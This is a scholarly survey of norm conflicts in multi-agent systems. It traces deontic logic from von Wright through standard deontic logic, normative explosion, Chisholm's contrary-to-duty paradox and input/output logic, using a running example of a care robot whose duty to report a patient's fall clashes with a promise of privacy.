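# Earlier approaches to norm conflicts in multi-agent systems and where they fail

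## What a norm conflict is and what counts as failing to handle one

A norm, in computer science as in law, is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits an agent to do something or bring something about, usually under a condition. A norm conflict occurs when fulfilling one norm means violating another. Such conflicts are a persistent problem in multi-agent systems, where several software agents act in a shared environment, because the agents may come from different makers, play several roles at once and sign new contracts while they run. Logicians had already encountered the problem in deontic logic, the formal study of obligation, permission and prohibition. Modern deontic logic dates from a 1951 paper by the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright.

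In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) claimed that existing approaches are insufficient for the conflicts that agents will meet in real domains. They said that the logical approaches suffer from normative explosion, in which a single conflict makes everything obligatory, and that most of them assume the outcome of every action is certain. They also said that approaches using rewards instead of logic have no principled way to determine which courses of action the norms allow. More recently, Van Berkel and Straßer (2025), in *Reasoning With and About Normative Conflicts*, found that most formal systems for resolving conflicts do not model how different kinds of conflict interact.

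### The parts of a norm

Authors disagree on what a norm must contain. *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems* (Santos, Zahn and colleagues, 2017) surveys some thirty ways of writing norms, all of which include a modality (obligation, prohibition or permission), a regulated behaviour, and an addressee. The behaviour is either an action or a state of affairs that the agent must achieve or avoid. The addressee may be a single agent, a role such as "nurse", or a whole organisation, in which case the norm binds whoever plays a role in it. Many authors also specify when the norm holds, by naming the dates, events or states that activate and deactivate it, and some specify where it holds. Some attach a sanction for violating the norm or a reward for fulfilling it.

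One norm in the survey, from a model of a stock exchange, shows most of these parts. The intermediary in a sale of shares (the addressee) must (the modality) agree to the terms of the contract upon signature (the behaviour), throughout the United States (the context), from noon until a second before midnight on one day in 2005 (the period). A norm with no stated period always applies, and one with no stated context applies everywhere in the system. Norms therefore overlap more often in a sparse notation than in a rich one, and some of the resulting conflicts would disappear if the designer could say more exactly when each norm holds.

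A multi-agent system counts as normative when it represents its norms explicitly, so that programs can read and reason about them. In *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) add that the agents can decide whether to follow the norms, and that the system specifies how far agents may change them. In practice, either the agents use the norms in their own decisions or the system enforces them through monitoring and sanctions, as Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues (2013) explain in *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems*. ISLANDER, a tool for specifying electronic institutions, is stricter and makes it impossible for an agent to violate a norm, which fits badly with Pigozzi and van der Torre's definition. This matters for conflicts because an agent that can break a norm can always escape a conflict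 by doing so and accepting the consequences, whereas an agent that the platform holds to two incompatible norms has no available action.

### Direct and indirect conflicts

O(p) denotes an obligation to do p, and F(p) denotes a prohibition on doing p. An agent under both O(p) and F(p) faces a direct conflict. A program can detect this conflict from the norms alone by checking that they have the same addressee and behaviour, overlapping periods and contexts, and opposed modalities. *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective* (Braga, Haeusler and Santos, 2017) repeats the well-known example of a soldier who has a duty to kill and a moral duty not to.

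An indirect conflict can be detected only with knowledge of the domain. An agent is obliged to do q, written O(q), and forbidden to do p, written F(p), but in its domain doing q involves doing p (q → p). *Norm Conflicts and Inconsistencies in Virtual Organisations* (Kollingbaum, Norman and colleagues, 2007) describes a research institute that has agreed with a company to analyse the company's data and not to disclose them. Two computing services can run the analysis. The free one requires its users to make their data public, and the institute cannot afford the commercial one. The institute therefore cannot keep the contract, but only someone who knows the terms of both services can see this, because nothing in the contract itself looks wrong.

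Two obligations can also conflict indirectly, if the agent cannot carry out both actions at the same time. *A paraconsistent multi-agent framework for dealing with normative conflicts* extends the notion to conflicts between the norms of different agents or groups, as when one agent must open a file that another must keep closed.

### Permissions, and a clash of terminology

Legal philosophers such as Hans Kelsen relied on the test that two norms conflict if it is impossible to comply with both. Hill (1987), in *A Functional Taxonomy of Normative Conflict*, illustrates it with a man named Smith, who receives two commands and disobeys one whatever he does. To apply the test, one restates each norm as a description of what is true when the addressee obeys it. The obligation O(p) becomes "p is done" and the prohibition F(p) becomes "p is not done". These statements cannot both be true, so an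 addressee who is under both norms must violate one.

A permission, written P(p), yields no such statement of conformity, because its holder may leave it unused. An agent under P(p) and F(p) can refrain from p and violate nothing. Hill nevertheless considered the test too restrictive. According to Braga and colleagues, he gave each permission two statements of conformity, one for an agent that uses it and one for an agent that does not, and the first conflicts with the prohibition. Counting this as a conflict also seems right in practice because, as Kollingbaum and colleagues point out, an agent has to settle which of its permissions override which prohibitions before it can tell which ways of fulfilling its obligations are open to it. A conflict over a permission can therefore be harmless on its own and still determine whether the agent can fulfil its obligations.

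Papers on norm conflicts use "conflict" and "inconsistency" in opposite ways. According to the survey, Elhag and colleagues (2000), in *On the Formal Analysis of Normative Conflicts*, call a clash between obligation and prohibition a "conflict" and a clash between permission and prohibition an "inconsistency". Kollingbaum, Norman and colleagues do the reverse. Usage varies even within one research group, as Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues call both cases conflicts in *Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environments via Unification and Constraints*. Li, whose work on institutions Santos and colleagues describe, distinguishes strong from weak conflicts, and Hill uses two terms of his own.

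| Authors | Obligation against prohibition | Permission against prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Elhag and colleagues | conflict | inconsistency |
| Kollingbaum, Norman and colleagues | inconsistency | conflict |
| Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues | conflict | conflict |
| Li | strong conflict | weak conflict |
| Hill | contradiction | collision |

It is safest to call both cases norm conflicts and to keep "inconsistency" for its meaning in logic, where a set of statements is inconsistent if a contradiction follows from it. Logically inconsistent norms can still be possible to comply with. In standard deontic logic, Pigozzi and van der Torre define F(p) as O(¬p), a duty to refrain from p, and P(p) as ¬O(¬p), the absence of that duty. P(p) and F(p) together are then a contradiction by definition, although an agent can comply with both. Braga and colleagues class this case as a conflict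 without logical inconsistency, which can hold only if permission means more than the absence of a prohibition.

A set of norms can be consistent and still be flawed. Alechina and colleagues imagine one rule that forbids drivers to cross a red light and another that forbids it but lets the driver make up for the violation by paying a fine. Whether these two rules conflict depends on what the fine is for, which a check for contradictions cannot determine.

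### A care robot with three norms

Suppose that a robot works in a nursing home under three norms:

- If a patient falls, the robot must report the fall to the nurse: fall → O(report).
- If a patient asks the robot to keep something private, the robot must not disclose it: request → F(disclose).
- In the evening the robot must recharge: evening → O(recharge).

One evening a patient falls and asks the robot to tell nobody.

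On most days the robot can obey all three norms, and someone who read them before it started work might well approve them. Now all three conditions hold at once. The duty to report conflicts indirectly with the duty of privacy, because reporting a fall discloses it (report → disclose). Changing when the robot reports doesn't help, because reporting the fall at any time breaks its promise to the patient, and never reporting it fails the nurse.

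Whether reporting also conflicts with recharging depends on the building and the battery. A robot that can send a message from its charging dock can do both at once. If it has to drive to the nurses' station, it can do one after the other if the evening is long enough and the battery lasts for the trip. If the battery might not last, there is some probability that the robot faces a second conflict.

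Counting norms also doesn't resolve the conflict, because the robot obeys two of the three whether it reports the fall and then recharges or says nothing and recharges. A small change in wording would remove the conflict. If the home permitted the robot to keep quiet at a patient's request instead of requiring it to, the robot could report the fall without violating any norm.

### Four kinds of failure

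Testing Kasenberg and Scheutz's claim requires a standard of failure. A reasonable standard is that a framework must detect the conflict and choose a course of action on stated grounds. Breaking a norm cannot itself count as failure, because the robot breaks one whatever it does. This report uses a working division of failures into four kinds, which is not established in the literature.

The most destructive failure is collapse, in which the framework derives a contradiction from the robot's norms and the facts of the evening, or derives that everything is obligatory. The robot would then have a duty to report the fall and a duty to conceal it, as well as duties to lock the ward and to switch itself off. The damage spreads from the two conflicting norms to every other norm, including those unrelated to falls.

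Other frameworks stay consistent but give no verdict. They keep both duties or withdraw both, which leaves the robot without an instruction. *Managing Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environment* (Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2007) describes the "paralysis" of agents that try to comply with all their norms. But here a robot that does nothing has in effect kept the secret, so inaction is not neutral. Handing the decision to a person is often sensible, but in this case asking the nurse would reveal the secret. How much the lack of a verdict matters depends on what the framework is for. The robot needs a verdict, but the legislator mentioned by Alechina and colleagues, who checks draft traffic rules for clashes, can do without one because she will rewrite the rules herself.

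A framework may also reach a verdict that rests on an arbitrary choice. If the program follows whichever norm its designer happened to enter first, swapping two lines in a file would make the robot do the opposite, even though nothing about the patient, the nurse or the home had changed. A ranking set by the home's management that puts reporting above privacy is not arbitrary in this sense, even for someone who would have ranked them differently. Numerical weights are harder to judge. If a designer gives reporting a weight of five and privacy a weight of three and cannot say where the numbers come from, the verdict follows correctly from weights that are themselves arbitrary. A fair check is whether the verdict would change with some detail that neither the patient nor the nurse would accept as a reason.

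Finally, a framework may miss the conflict. A program that compares norms only by the names of the actions finds "report" in one norm and "disclose" in another, and passes the set as free of conflict. The robot then obeys whichever norm its program acts on, and nobody learns of the violation until someone complains. *Indirect Normative Conflict* (2015) observed that few approaches look for such indirect conflicts. Of the 28 detection papers classified in the later survey by Santos and colleagues, however, 18 present methods that can find at least some of them, though several of these are successive papers by the same groups. These methods still depend on someone having written down the relevant facts, for instance that reporting a fall discloses it. Every detection method in the survey is also limited to conflicts between two norms. If the robot had three errands and enough charge for any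 two of them, each pair would pass the check and the robot would still run out of charge before finishing the third.

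## The first deontic logics, 1951 to about 1980, and why one conflict makes everything obligatory

### From von Wright to the standard system

Philosophers compared duty with necessity long before anyone put the comparison into symbols. Fourteenth-century logicians treated an act as permitted when refraining from it was not obligatory, just as a statement is possible when its negation is not necessary. Leibniz later described the obligatory as what it is necessary for a good person to do, according to the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Gabbay, Horty and colleagues, 2013). Ernst Mally published a symbolic system in 1926, but it failed because one could prove in it that whatever ought to be the case is the case. Føllesdal and Hilpinen (1971), in *Deontic logic*, traced this flaw to a confusion between reading "if p, then q" as a plain fact and reading it as a necessity.

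Von Wright's 1951 paper avoided the flaw by modelling obligation on necessity. He applied "obligatory" and "permitted" to acts, but later logicians applied them to statements, so O(p) now usually reads "it is obligatory that p". His principles included that, for any act, either doing it or not doing it is permitted. No act can then be both obligatory and forbidden, so the first modern deontic logic ruled out direct conflicts.

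Its textbook successor is standard deontic logic, or SDL. To ordinary propositional logic it adds two axioms and a rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) lists as follows:

- K: O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q)). If it is obligatory that q holds whenever p does, and p is obligatory, then q is obligatory.
- D: O(p) → ¬O(¬p). What is obligatory is permitted.
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem of the logic, then so is O(p).

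Necessitation is odd as a claim about duty, since it makes "it rains or it does not rain" obligatory. Logicians accept it mostly for convenience, because it makes SDL a normal modal logic, and they know the mathematics of those logics well.

Two more principles follow, and both matter for conflicts. Inheritance means that whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory. If p → q is a theorem, necessitation gives O(p → q), and K then gives O(p) → O(q). Aggregation means that if p and q are each obligatory, then p ∧ q is obligatory. The proof starts from the tautology p → (q → (p ∧ q)). Inheritance gives O(p) → O(q → (p ∧ q)), and K then yields O(p ∧ q) from O(p) and O(q).

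The usual interpretation uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. For any given world, some worlds are ideal, meaning that everything obligatory in the given world happens in them. O(p) is true if p holds in every ideal world, P(p) if p holds in at least one, and F(p) if p holds in none. The interpretation also requires at least one ideal world for every given world, which makes D valid. If p and ¬p were both obligatory, both would have to hold in that ideal world, which is impossible.

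SDL therefore assumes that some possible course of events satisfies every obligation at once. The same assumption appears when one ranks worlds from better to worse. Goble (2003) proved in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I* that SDL corresponds to a single ranking in which every two worlds are comparable. An agent whose two masters rank worlds differently does not fit a single ranking.

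### From one conflict to every obligation

Suppose that someone has promised Jones to meet him now and has promised Smith not to meet Jones now. Let p stand for the meeting. With axiom D, the contradiction takes three steps:

1. O(p), from the promise to Jones.
2. O(¬p), from the promise to Smith.
3. ¬O(¬p), from line 1 and D, which contradicts line 2.

In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, including O(q) for any q. The careless friend therefore has a duty to perform every act and also a duty not to perform it.

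It is tempting to blame D and delete it. Lines 1 and 2 then no longer contradict each other, but the damage returns by another route:

1. O(p).
2. O(¬p).
3. O(p ∧ ¬p), by aggregation.
4. (p ∧ ¬p) → q, a tautology for any q.
5. O(q), by inheritance from lines 3 and 4.

This is deontic explosion, which Kasenberg and Scheutz call normative explosion. In possible-worlds terms, without D there may be no ideal world, and every statement is then trivially true in all ideal worlds. Everything is therefore obligatory and nothing is permitted, yet the logic remains consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that every normal modal logic has this problem, so adding axioms cannot fix it as long as the logic stays normal.

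Restricting aggregation to logically compatible obligations does not solve the problem. The restriction would block line 3, which looks like the weak point because nobody thinks that two incompatible promises create a duty to do the impossible. But inheritance still gives O(p ∨ q) from O(p), since p entails p ∨ q. If q can happen without p, then ¬p and p ∨ q are compatible, so the restricted rule combines O(¬p) and O(p ∨ q) into O(¬p ∧ (p ∨ q)). Since ¬p ∧ (p ∨ q) entails q, inheritance then gives O(q). If q can happen only together with p, the same argument works with p and ¬p exchanged. Every possible act therefore becomes obligatory, even though no line of the proof contains a contradictory obligation.

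### Two acts that exclude each other

Most conflicts in practice involve two different acts, where the circumstances prevent the agent from doing both. In 1962, the philosopher E. J. Lemmon discussed a case from Plato. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it with a parent who has agreed to meet a friend for lunch at noon and whose child starts to choke at noon. Kasenberg and Scheutz, following Goble, define such a conflict as O(p) ∧ O(q) ∧ ¬◇(p ∧ q), where ◇ means "it is possible that". Both acts are obligatory, but it is not possible to do both.

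SDL alone does not represent this as a conflict. Lunch and the hospital are logically independent, so there are worlds in which the parent manages both, and SDL counts those worlds as the ideal ones. By aggregation, the parent then has a duty to do both, even though nobody could.

The contradiction appears when one adds the principle that ought implies can, often credited to Kant and written O(p) → ◇p:

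1. O(p) and O(q).
2. ¬◇(p ∧ q).
3. O(p ∧ q), by aggregation from line 1.
4. ◇(p ∧ q), by ought implies can from line 3, which contradicts line 2.

A logic that includes this principle respects the limits of the real world, but it collapses whenever those limits force a choice between obligations. Dropping the principle restores consistency, but the parent is again required to be in two places at noon.

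Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger independently found a version of deontic logic in which "ought implies can" is a theorem. They introduced a constant, d, which in Kanger's form means "all normative demands are met". They defined O(p) as □(d → p), where □ means "necessarily", so an act is obligatory if meeting all demands requires it. Their remaining axiom is ◇d, which means that it is possible to meet all demands. If p and q are both obligatory but cannot both happen, meeting all demands is impossible, which contradicts the axiom. The system therefore rules out norm conflicts.

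### The care robot in standard deontic logic

For the care robot, on the evening when a patient falls and asks for silence, the derivation runs as follows:

1. O(report), from the fall and the first norm.
2. O(¬disclose), from the request and the second norm.
3. report → disclose, because reporting a fall discloses it.
4. O(disclose), by inheritance from lines 1 and 3.
5. ¬O(¬disclose), by D from line 4, which contradicts line 2.

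If the designer deletes D, lines 2 and 4 still imply, by aggregation and inheritance, that everything is obligatory. One of the new duties is to leave the battery uncharged, although the recharging norm has nothing to do with the fall or the secret.

Line 3 needs care because inheritance applies only to what follows logically, so the designer has to enter "reporting a fall discloses it" as a law that holds in every world. If the program records it only as true this evening, line 4 does not follow. In the ideal worlds, the robot then reports the fall without disclosing it, and no contradiction follows. The same norms therefore either make everything obligatory or leave the conflict undetected, depending on how the designer recorded this one fact.

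SDL also cannot represent how likely the robot is to fulfil both duties. Suppose it has to drive to the nurses' station to report, and has one chance in twenty of getting back to its dock before its battery runs out. Doing both is possible, so the principle that ought implies can is satisfied and SDL makes both obligatory. If the chance drops to zero, the duties conflict and everything becomes obligatory. This supports Kasenberg and Scheutz's complaint that logical approaches tend to assume that outcomes are certain.

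Weakening the privacy norm to a permission doesn't remove the contradiction either. SDL treats permission as the absence of a contrary duty, so permission not to disclose amounts to ¬O(disclose). This contradicts O(disclose) on line 4 without any use of D, even though the robot could lawfully report the fall.

### Chisholm's example and rules about violations

In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that SDL can fail even when no norm conflicts with another. His example has four sentences:

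1. Jones ought to go to the assistance of his neighbours: O(g).
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming: O(g → t).
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: ¬g → O(¬t).
4. Jones does not go: ¬g.

The sentences describe an ordinary lapse. Jones could have obeyed every norm by going and announcing his visit. He stayed at home, which violates one duty, but he can still obey the rule against a false announcement. Yet K turns the second sentence into O(g) → O(t), and together with the first sentence this gives O(t). The third and fourth sentences give O(¬t). By D, O(t) and O(¬t) contradict each other.

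The two conditional norms have different forms here, but giving them the same form makes one of them a logical consequence of another sentence, when it ought to carry information of its own. Rewriting the third sentence to match the second gives O(¬g → ¬t). This already follows from O(g) by inheritance, since g entails "if not g, then anything". O(¬g → t) follows in the same way, so on this reading the duty to go would by itself require both t and ¬t if Jones stays at home. Rewriting the second sentence to match the third gives g → O(t), which is true merely because Jones does not go.

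Chisholm's third sentence is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a norm that comes into force because someone has violated another norm. Such norms make up much of any working rule book. For example, a late borrower must pay a fine, and a supplier who delivers faulty goods must replace them. Braga and colleagues give two reasons why multi-agent systems need contrary-to-duty obligations. The agents are autonomous and may break a norm to pursue their own goals, and fault-tolerant systems must specify a corrective action for each failure.

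They illustrate the problem with the Contract Net, a standard protocol where an agent announces a task, other agents bid for it, and one of them wins the award. In their version, all agents must bid, an award must follow the bidding, and there must be no award if the bidding did not happen as required. If a single agent refuses to bid, the situation matches Chisholm's four sentences, and SDL derives both that there must be an award and that there must not be, so any one agent can make the whole system's reasoning inconsistent.

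Philosophers responded by treating conditional obligation as a separate notion, written O(q|p) for "given p, q is obligatory". They disagreed about when this makes q obligatory unconditionally. Some said it does when p is true, which gives Jones a duty not to announce himself. Others said it does when p is obligatory, which gives him a duty to announce himself. Accepting both rules restores the contradiction, so each camp had to reject a rule that looks natural. A common compromise applies the first rule only once p can no longer be changed, for instance because it is too late for Jones to go.

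Forrester's example of the gentle murderer, published in 1984, is a problem for those who derive an unconditional obligation from a conditional one when its condition is true. Doe ought not to kill his mother, but if he does kill her, he ought to do it gently. He is going to kill her, so he ought to kill her gently. Killing her gently entails killing her, so by inheritance he ought to kill her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that one must either block the step from the conditional norm or reject inheritance.

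Conditional obligations solve the problem in Chisholm's case but still don't allow for norm conflicts. In Bengt Hansson's influential 1969 interpretation, O(q|p) holds if q is true in all the best worlds where p is true. The best worlds where a patient falls and asks for silence can't all contain a disclosure and all lack one, so the care robot's two duties still can't be stated together without contradiction.

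### Whether duties really conflict

A defender of SDL can argue that it is right to exclude conflicts because there are none. The philosopher W. D. Ross had distinguished prima facie duties, which hold unless something more important overrides them, from what a person ought to do all things considered. The parent with the choking child has a prima facie duty to turn up for lunch, but all things considered ought only to go to the hospital. If O stands only for all-things-considered duties, most apparent conflicts are resolved before the logic is applied. Those that remain are moral dilemmas, in which neither duty overrides the other.

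Bernard Williams argued in *Ethical Consistency* (1965) that such cases are real. Someone who finds that two of his beliefs conflict has reason to abandon one, and nothing of it remains once he does. But someone who breaks one promise in order to keep another may reasonably go on regretting the broken one, as if the duty still stood. Williams concluded that both obligations hold. He kept the principle that ought implies can, and gave up aggregation to avoid a duty to do the impossible.

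In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), Ruth Barcan Marcus, a founder of modern modal logic, argued that a moral code can produce dilemmas and still be consistent. She defined a set of rules as consistent if there are possible circumstances in which people can obey all of them. Her example was a two-player card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. The rules conflict when a red ace meets a black two, because the ace is higher but the two is black. They are still consistent, because the cards might fall in an order where no such conflict arises.

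By this definition the care robot's norms are consistent, since on an evening without a fall it can obey all of them. SDL gives the same result for the norms alone, because they have a model in which nobody falls. The contradiction arises only after someone adds that a patient has fallen and asked for privacy. Since the norms are consistent and these facts are plainly possible, the contradiction must depend on D and the other principles, which amount to assuming that if norms could all be obeyed in some situation, they can all be obeyed in this one.

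Marcus's definition of consistency is easy to satisfy, though. A rule requiring the robot to report every fall and a rule requiring it to keep every fall secret also count as consistent, because patients might never fall. Someone checking a rule book needs to know whether the rules conflict in cases that are likely to arise, and her definition does not test for that.

Earl Conee, in *Against Moral Dilemmas* (1982), denied that regret proves anything about duty, since a person can feel bad about an outcome without having done wrong. Alan Donagan made a narrower claim in *Consistency in Rationalist Moral Systems* (1984). Following Thomas Aquinas, he accepted that people can face conflicting duties because of an earlier wrong, such as making two incompatible promises, but denied that a sound moral system could impose such a conflict on someone who had done nothing wrong. The care robot has done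 nothing wrong, so Donagan's view would place the fault with the managers who gave it both norms. That is plausible, but it doesn't settle what the robot should do.

In *Moral conflict and its structure*, Brink (1994) accepted that some conflicts have no solution but denied that they are dilemmas. In his view, the only real obligation in such a case is to satisfy one duty or the other. The robot must then either report the fall or keep it secret. This obligation still forbids the robot to gossip about the fall to other patients without informing the nurse, but it does not settle which duty the robot should fulfil.

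Those who deny dilemmas may be right about morality, but that would not make SDL suitable for software. Their claim is about what an agent ought to do once every consideration has been weighed, whereas a program receives norms as managers, customers and legislators issue them. A norm also differs from a statement about norms. "You may park here for one hour" creates a permission when the council announces it, and describes one when a passer-by repeats it. The statement that the home's rules require a report and require silence is a description of this kind, and it is true even if the robot ought, all things considered, to do only one of these. A logic limited to final duties needs an earlier procedure to work out which duties are final, and SDL contains none.

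### The principles behind the explosion

Goble's *Normative conflicts and the logic of 'ought'* (2009) starts from the observation that conflicts are common in everyday life but logically impossible in standard deontic logic. Each derivation that takes one conflict and concludes that everything is obligatory relies on several principles together. There is more than one such derivation, and a logic that tolerates conflict has to block them all.

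| Conflict | Principles used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(p) and O(¬p) | D | contradiction |
| O(p) and O(¬p) | aggregation, inheritance, and the rule that a contradiction entails everything | every act is obligatory |
| O(p) and O(¬p) | aggregation of compatible duties only, inheritance | every possible act is obligatory |
| O(p) and O(q), not possible together | aggregation, ought implies can | contradiction |

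Inheritance had critics long before anyone connected it with explosion. Around 1200 the theologian Stephen Langton observed that a man can visit his sick father only if the father is sick, yet a man who wills the visit does not will the sickness. The Gabbay and colleagues volume restates this for duty: the son ought to visit, but it isn't true that the father ought to be sick. In 1941 the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross pointed out that, by the same principle, a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it. Likewise, the care robot can report a patient's fall only if the patient has fallen, so by inheritance its duty to report implies that the patient ought to have fallen.

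Yet inheritance is also useful for detecting conflicts. The step from "report" to "disclose" revealed the robot's conflict, and *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) bases its detection method on inheritance. Aggregation is just as hard to do without, because a robot that has a duty to fetch the medicine and another to fetch the water should conclude that it has to bring both.

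Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge formal ways to block the explosion, but object that each weakens some principle that logicians had considered self-evident. Their charge of normative explosion is therefore accurate for SDL and every normal modal logic, but it does not automatically apply to logics that give up aggregation, inheritance or the classical treatment of contradictions. In the 2009 paper they cite for the problem, Goble found the earlier logics of this sort unsatisfactory by three criteria and proposed a new one, claiming that it meets all three.

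## Logics that tolerate conflict, 1973 to the 2010s, and the verdicts they withhold

### Limits on aggregation

To stop the explosion, logicians first gave up aggregation. If O(p) and O(¬p) no longer imply O(p ∧ ¬p), someone who has made two incompatible promises has two duties but no duty to do the impossible. They also had to drop axiom D, which rules out such a pair of duties. Inheritance is then harmless, because whatever it yields follows from one of the two promises alone. Bernard Williams had already argued for giving up aggregation, and Bas van Fraassen gave the idea a formal semantics in *Values and the Heart's Command* (1973).

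The American philosopher John Horty showed what a logic loses if aggregation goes entirely. Pigozzi and van der Torre repeat his example of a man named Smith:

1. Smith ought either to fight in the army or to do alternative service: O(f ∨ s).
2. Smith ought not to fight: O(¬f).
3. Therefore Smith ought to do alternative service: O(s).

Aggregation combines the premises into O((f ∨ s) ∧ ¬f), and inheritance then gives O(s). Without aggregation, O(s) does not follow, because neither premise alone entails it. This is a serious drawback, since Smith's duties do not conflict and he can obey both by serving.

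Allowing aggregation only for compatible duties saves the argument but also brings back the explosion that runs through O(p ∨ q). The two derivations have the same form and differ only in where the "or" comes from. Smith's country issued "fight or serve" as a requirement in its own right. The duty to do p or q, by contrast, is only a weaker statement of the duty to do p, so it gives no support to q once p is ruled out. A logic that records only the formulas O(f ∨ s) and O(p ∨ q), and not their origin, cannot distinguish the two cases.

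Van Fraassen's semantics separates them because it compares possible outcomes by which of the commands in force each one fulfils. An act is obligatory if some outcome that includes it fulfils a set of commands that cannot all be fulfilled without it. Smith can fulfil both commands, but only by serving and not fighting, so service is obligatory. With two incompatible promises, meeting fulfils one and staying away fulfils the other, so meeting and staying away are both obligatory. An unrelated act q is not obligatory, because someone who does q could keep the same promises without doing it.

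Goble developed another remedy, which keeps aggregation and restricts inheritance. According to Pigozzi and van der Torre, this saves the Smith argument. But aggregation alone only gives Smith a duty to serve without fighting, and deriving a duty to serve from that still requires some inheritance. In one of Goble's systems, an obligation passes to whatever it entails only if the obligatory act is also permissible, meaning that there is no duty against it. The user therefore has to add the premise that Smith has no duty against serving without fighting. This is easy for one soldier, but a program with several hundred norms would need such a premise for every act from which it draws a conclusion.

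### Default rules and extensions

In 1980 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter published a logic for rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly". A default rule, as Olson and colleagues explain, has a prerequisite, one or more justifications and a consequent. Someone who has established the prerequisite may add the consequent if each justification is consistent with what they already accept. Logicians call such systems nonmonotonic because new information can force someone to withdraw a conclusion, which never happens in classical logic.

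An extension is a set of conclusions that a reasoner reaches by starting from the known facts and applying the rules until no more apply. In general, the reasoner must also check that every justification he relied on is still consistent with the finished set. He can skip this check if each rule's only justification is its own consequent.

The usual example is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. One rule is that Quakers are pacifists, barring evidence to the contrary, and another is that Republicans are not, with the same exception. Whichever rule the reasoner applies first blocks the other. The rules therefore produce two extensions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he is not, and neither contains a contradiction.

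Horty's *Moral dilemmas and nonmonotonic logic* (1994) built on van Fraassen's account by connecting it with nonmonotonic reasoning. Horty represents the norm "if p, then q is obligatory" as a default rule with p as its prerequisite and q as both its justification and its consequent. For a finite list of unconditional commands, the acts that are obligatory on van Fraassen's account are then exactly those that belong to at least one extension.

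Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) offers two ways to derive obligations when there are several extensions. On the bold, or credulous, reading, an act is obligatory if at least one extension supports it. An act and its opposite can then both be obligatory. On the cautious, or sceptical, reading, an act is obligatory only if every extension supports it, so obligations never conflict. Smith's two commands produce a single extension, and both readings require him to serve.

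If the care robot computed just one extension and acted on it, its verdict would be arbitrary, because the extension it reached first would depend on the order in which it applied the rules.

### Norms as pairs

A norm such as "report every fall" is neither true nor false, though the robot can obey or break it and people can criticise it in the light of other norms. Walter Dubislav and Jørgen Jørgensen pointed out in the 1930s that this is awkward for a logic of norms, because logic normally studies which truths follow from which. In *What is Input/Output Logic?* (2003), Makinson and van der Torre complained that deontic logicians still joined norms with "and", "or" and "not" as if they were statements. Their own system, which they first published in 2000, keeps norms out of its formulas.

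In input/output logic a norm is an ordered pair (a, x), where a is a condition and x is what ought to be the case when a holds. Given a set G of norms and a set A of facts, the simplest version finds the obligations in three steps:

1. Work out everything that follows logically from the facts.
2. Collect x from each pair (a, x) whose condition a is among the results.
3. Work out everything that follows logically from the collected statements.

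In symbols, out(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A))). Cn(A) is the set of all logical consequences of A, and G(B) is the set of second members of the pairs in G whose first members are in B. A statement is obligatory if it belongs to the output. Facts do not automatically become part of the output, so the robot's duty to report a fall no longer implies that the patient ought to have fallen.

Makinson and van der Torre also defined stronger versions. One permits reasoning by cases. Suppose the home requires a report after any fall and after any seizure, and the robot knows only that the patient has had one or the other. This version gives a duty to report, which the simplest version does not. Another permits reuse, so that an obligation can serve as the condition of a further norm.

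Reuse is more contentious. Pigozzi and van der Torre discuss an example from Sven Ove Hansson in which John owes Peter $1000 and must pay it, and Peter must write a receipt if John pays. With reuse, Peter must write the receipt even before John has paid. For multi-agent systems, they propose that each agent reuse only its own obligations, since it can assume that it will comply but not that others will.

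This choice also affects which conflicts appear. Suppose the care robot must stay with the patient once it has reported a fall, and there is no charging dock there. With reuse, the conflict between staying and recharging appears as soon as the patient falls, when the robot can still plan for it. In the simplest version, it appears only after the robot has sent its report.

So far a conflict is as destructive as before, because in the last step contradictory statements in the output entail everything. *Constraints for Input/Output Logics* (2001), by Makinson and van der Torre, adds a check that the output is consistent with the facts. If it is not, one looks for the maximal sets of norms that pass the check, which are those that would fail it if any other norm from G were added. This comes close to Reiter's method. They report that in a version where outputs are reusable and facts pass into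 the output, his extensions are exactly the largest outputs that the maximal sets produce.

The check also handles Chisholm's example, in which Jones stays at home instead of going to his neighbours. Any set that contains the norm to go yields an output that contradicts this fact, so the only maximal set consists of the two norms about announcing a visit. Its output is that Jones must not announce one, which seemed to be the right result.

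But the output no longer includes the duty to go, although Jones has violated it. Makinson and van der Torre thought this reasonable if the fact can no longer be changed, and doubtful if it can. They gave the example of a cottage whose owner may not keep a dog, and must put up a warning sign if there is one. If the dog cannot be removed, only the duty to put up a sign is still useful. If the owner could still give the dog away, he should also be told of his duty not to keep one.

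### The care robot in input/output logic

For the care robot, G consists of the pairs (fall, report), (request, ¬disclose) and (evening, recharge). The facts are that a patient has fallen, that the patient has asked for privacy, that it is evening, and that report → disclose. The calculation runs as follows:

1. All three conditions hold, so the norms together yield report, ¬disclose and recharge.
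2. These three are consistent with one another but not with report → disclose, so the full set of norms fails the check.
3. Two maximal sets pass. One consists of the norms on reporting and recharging, the other of the norms on privacy and recharging.
4. The outputs are everything that follows from report and recharge, and everything that follows from ¬disclose and recharge.

On the cautious reading, the robot must recharge. The two outputs also share the statement "report or do not disclose". This amounts to the either-or duty that Brink proposed for such cases, and it does not settle which to do. On the bold reading, reporting, keeping silent and recharging are each obligatory, but doing all three together is not.

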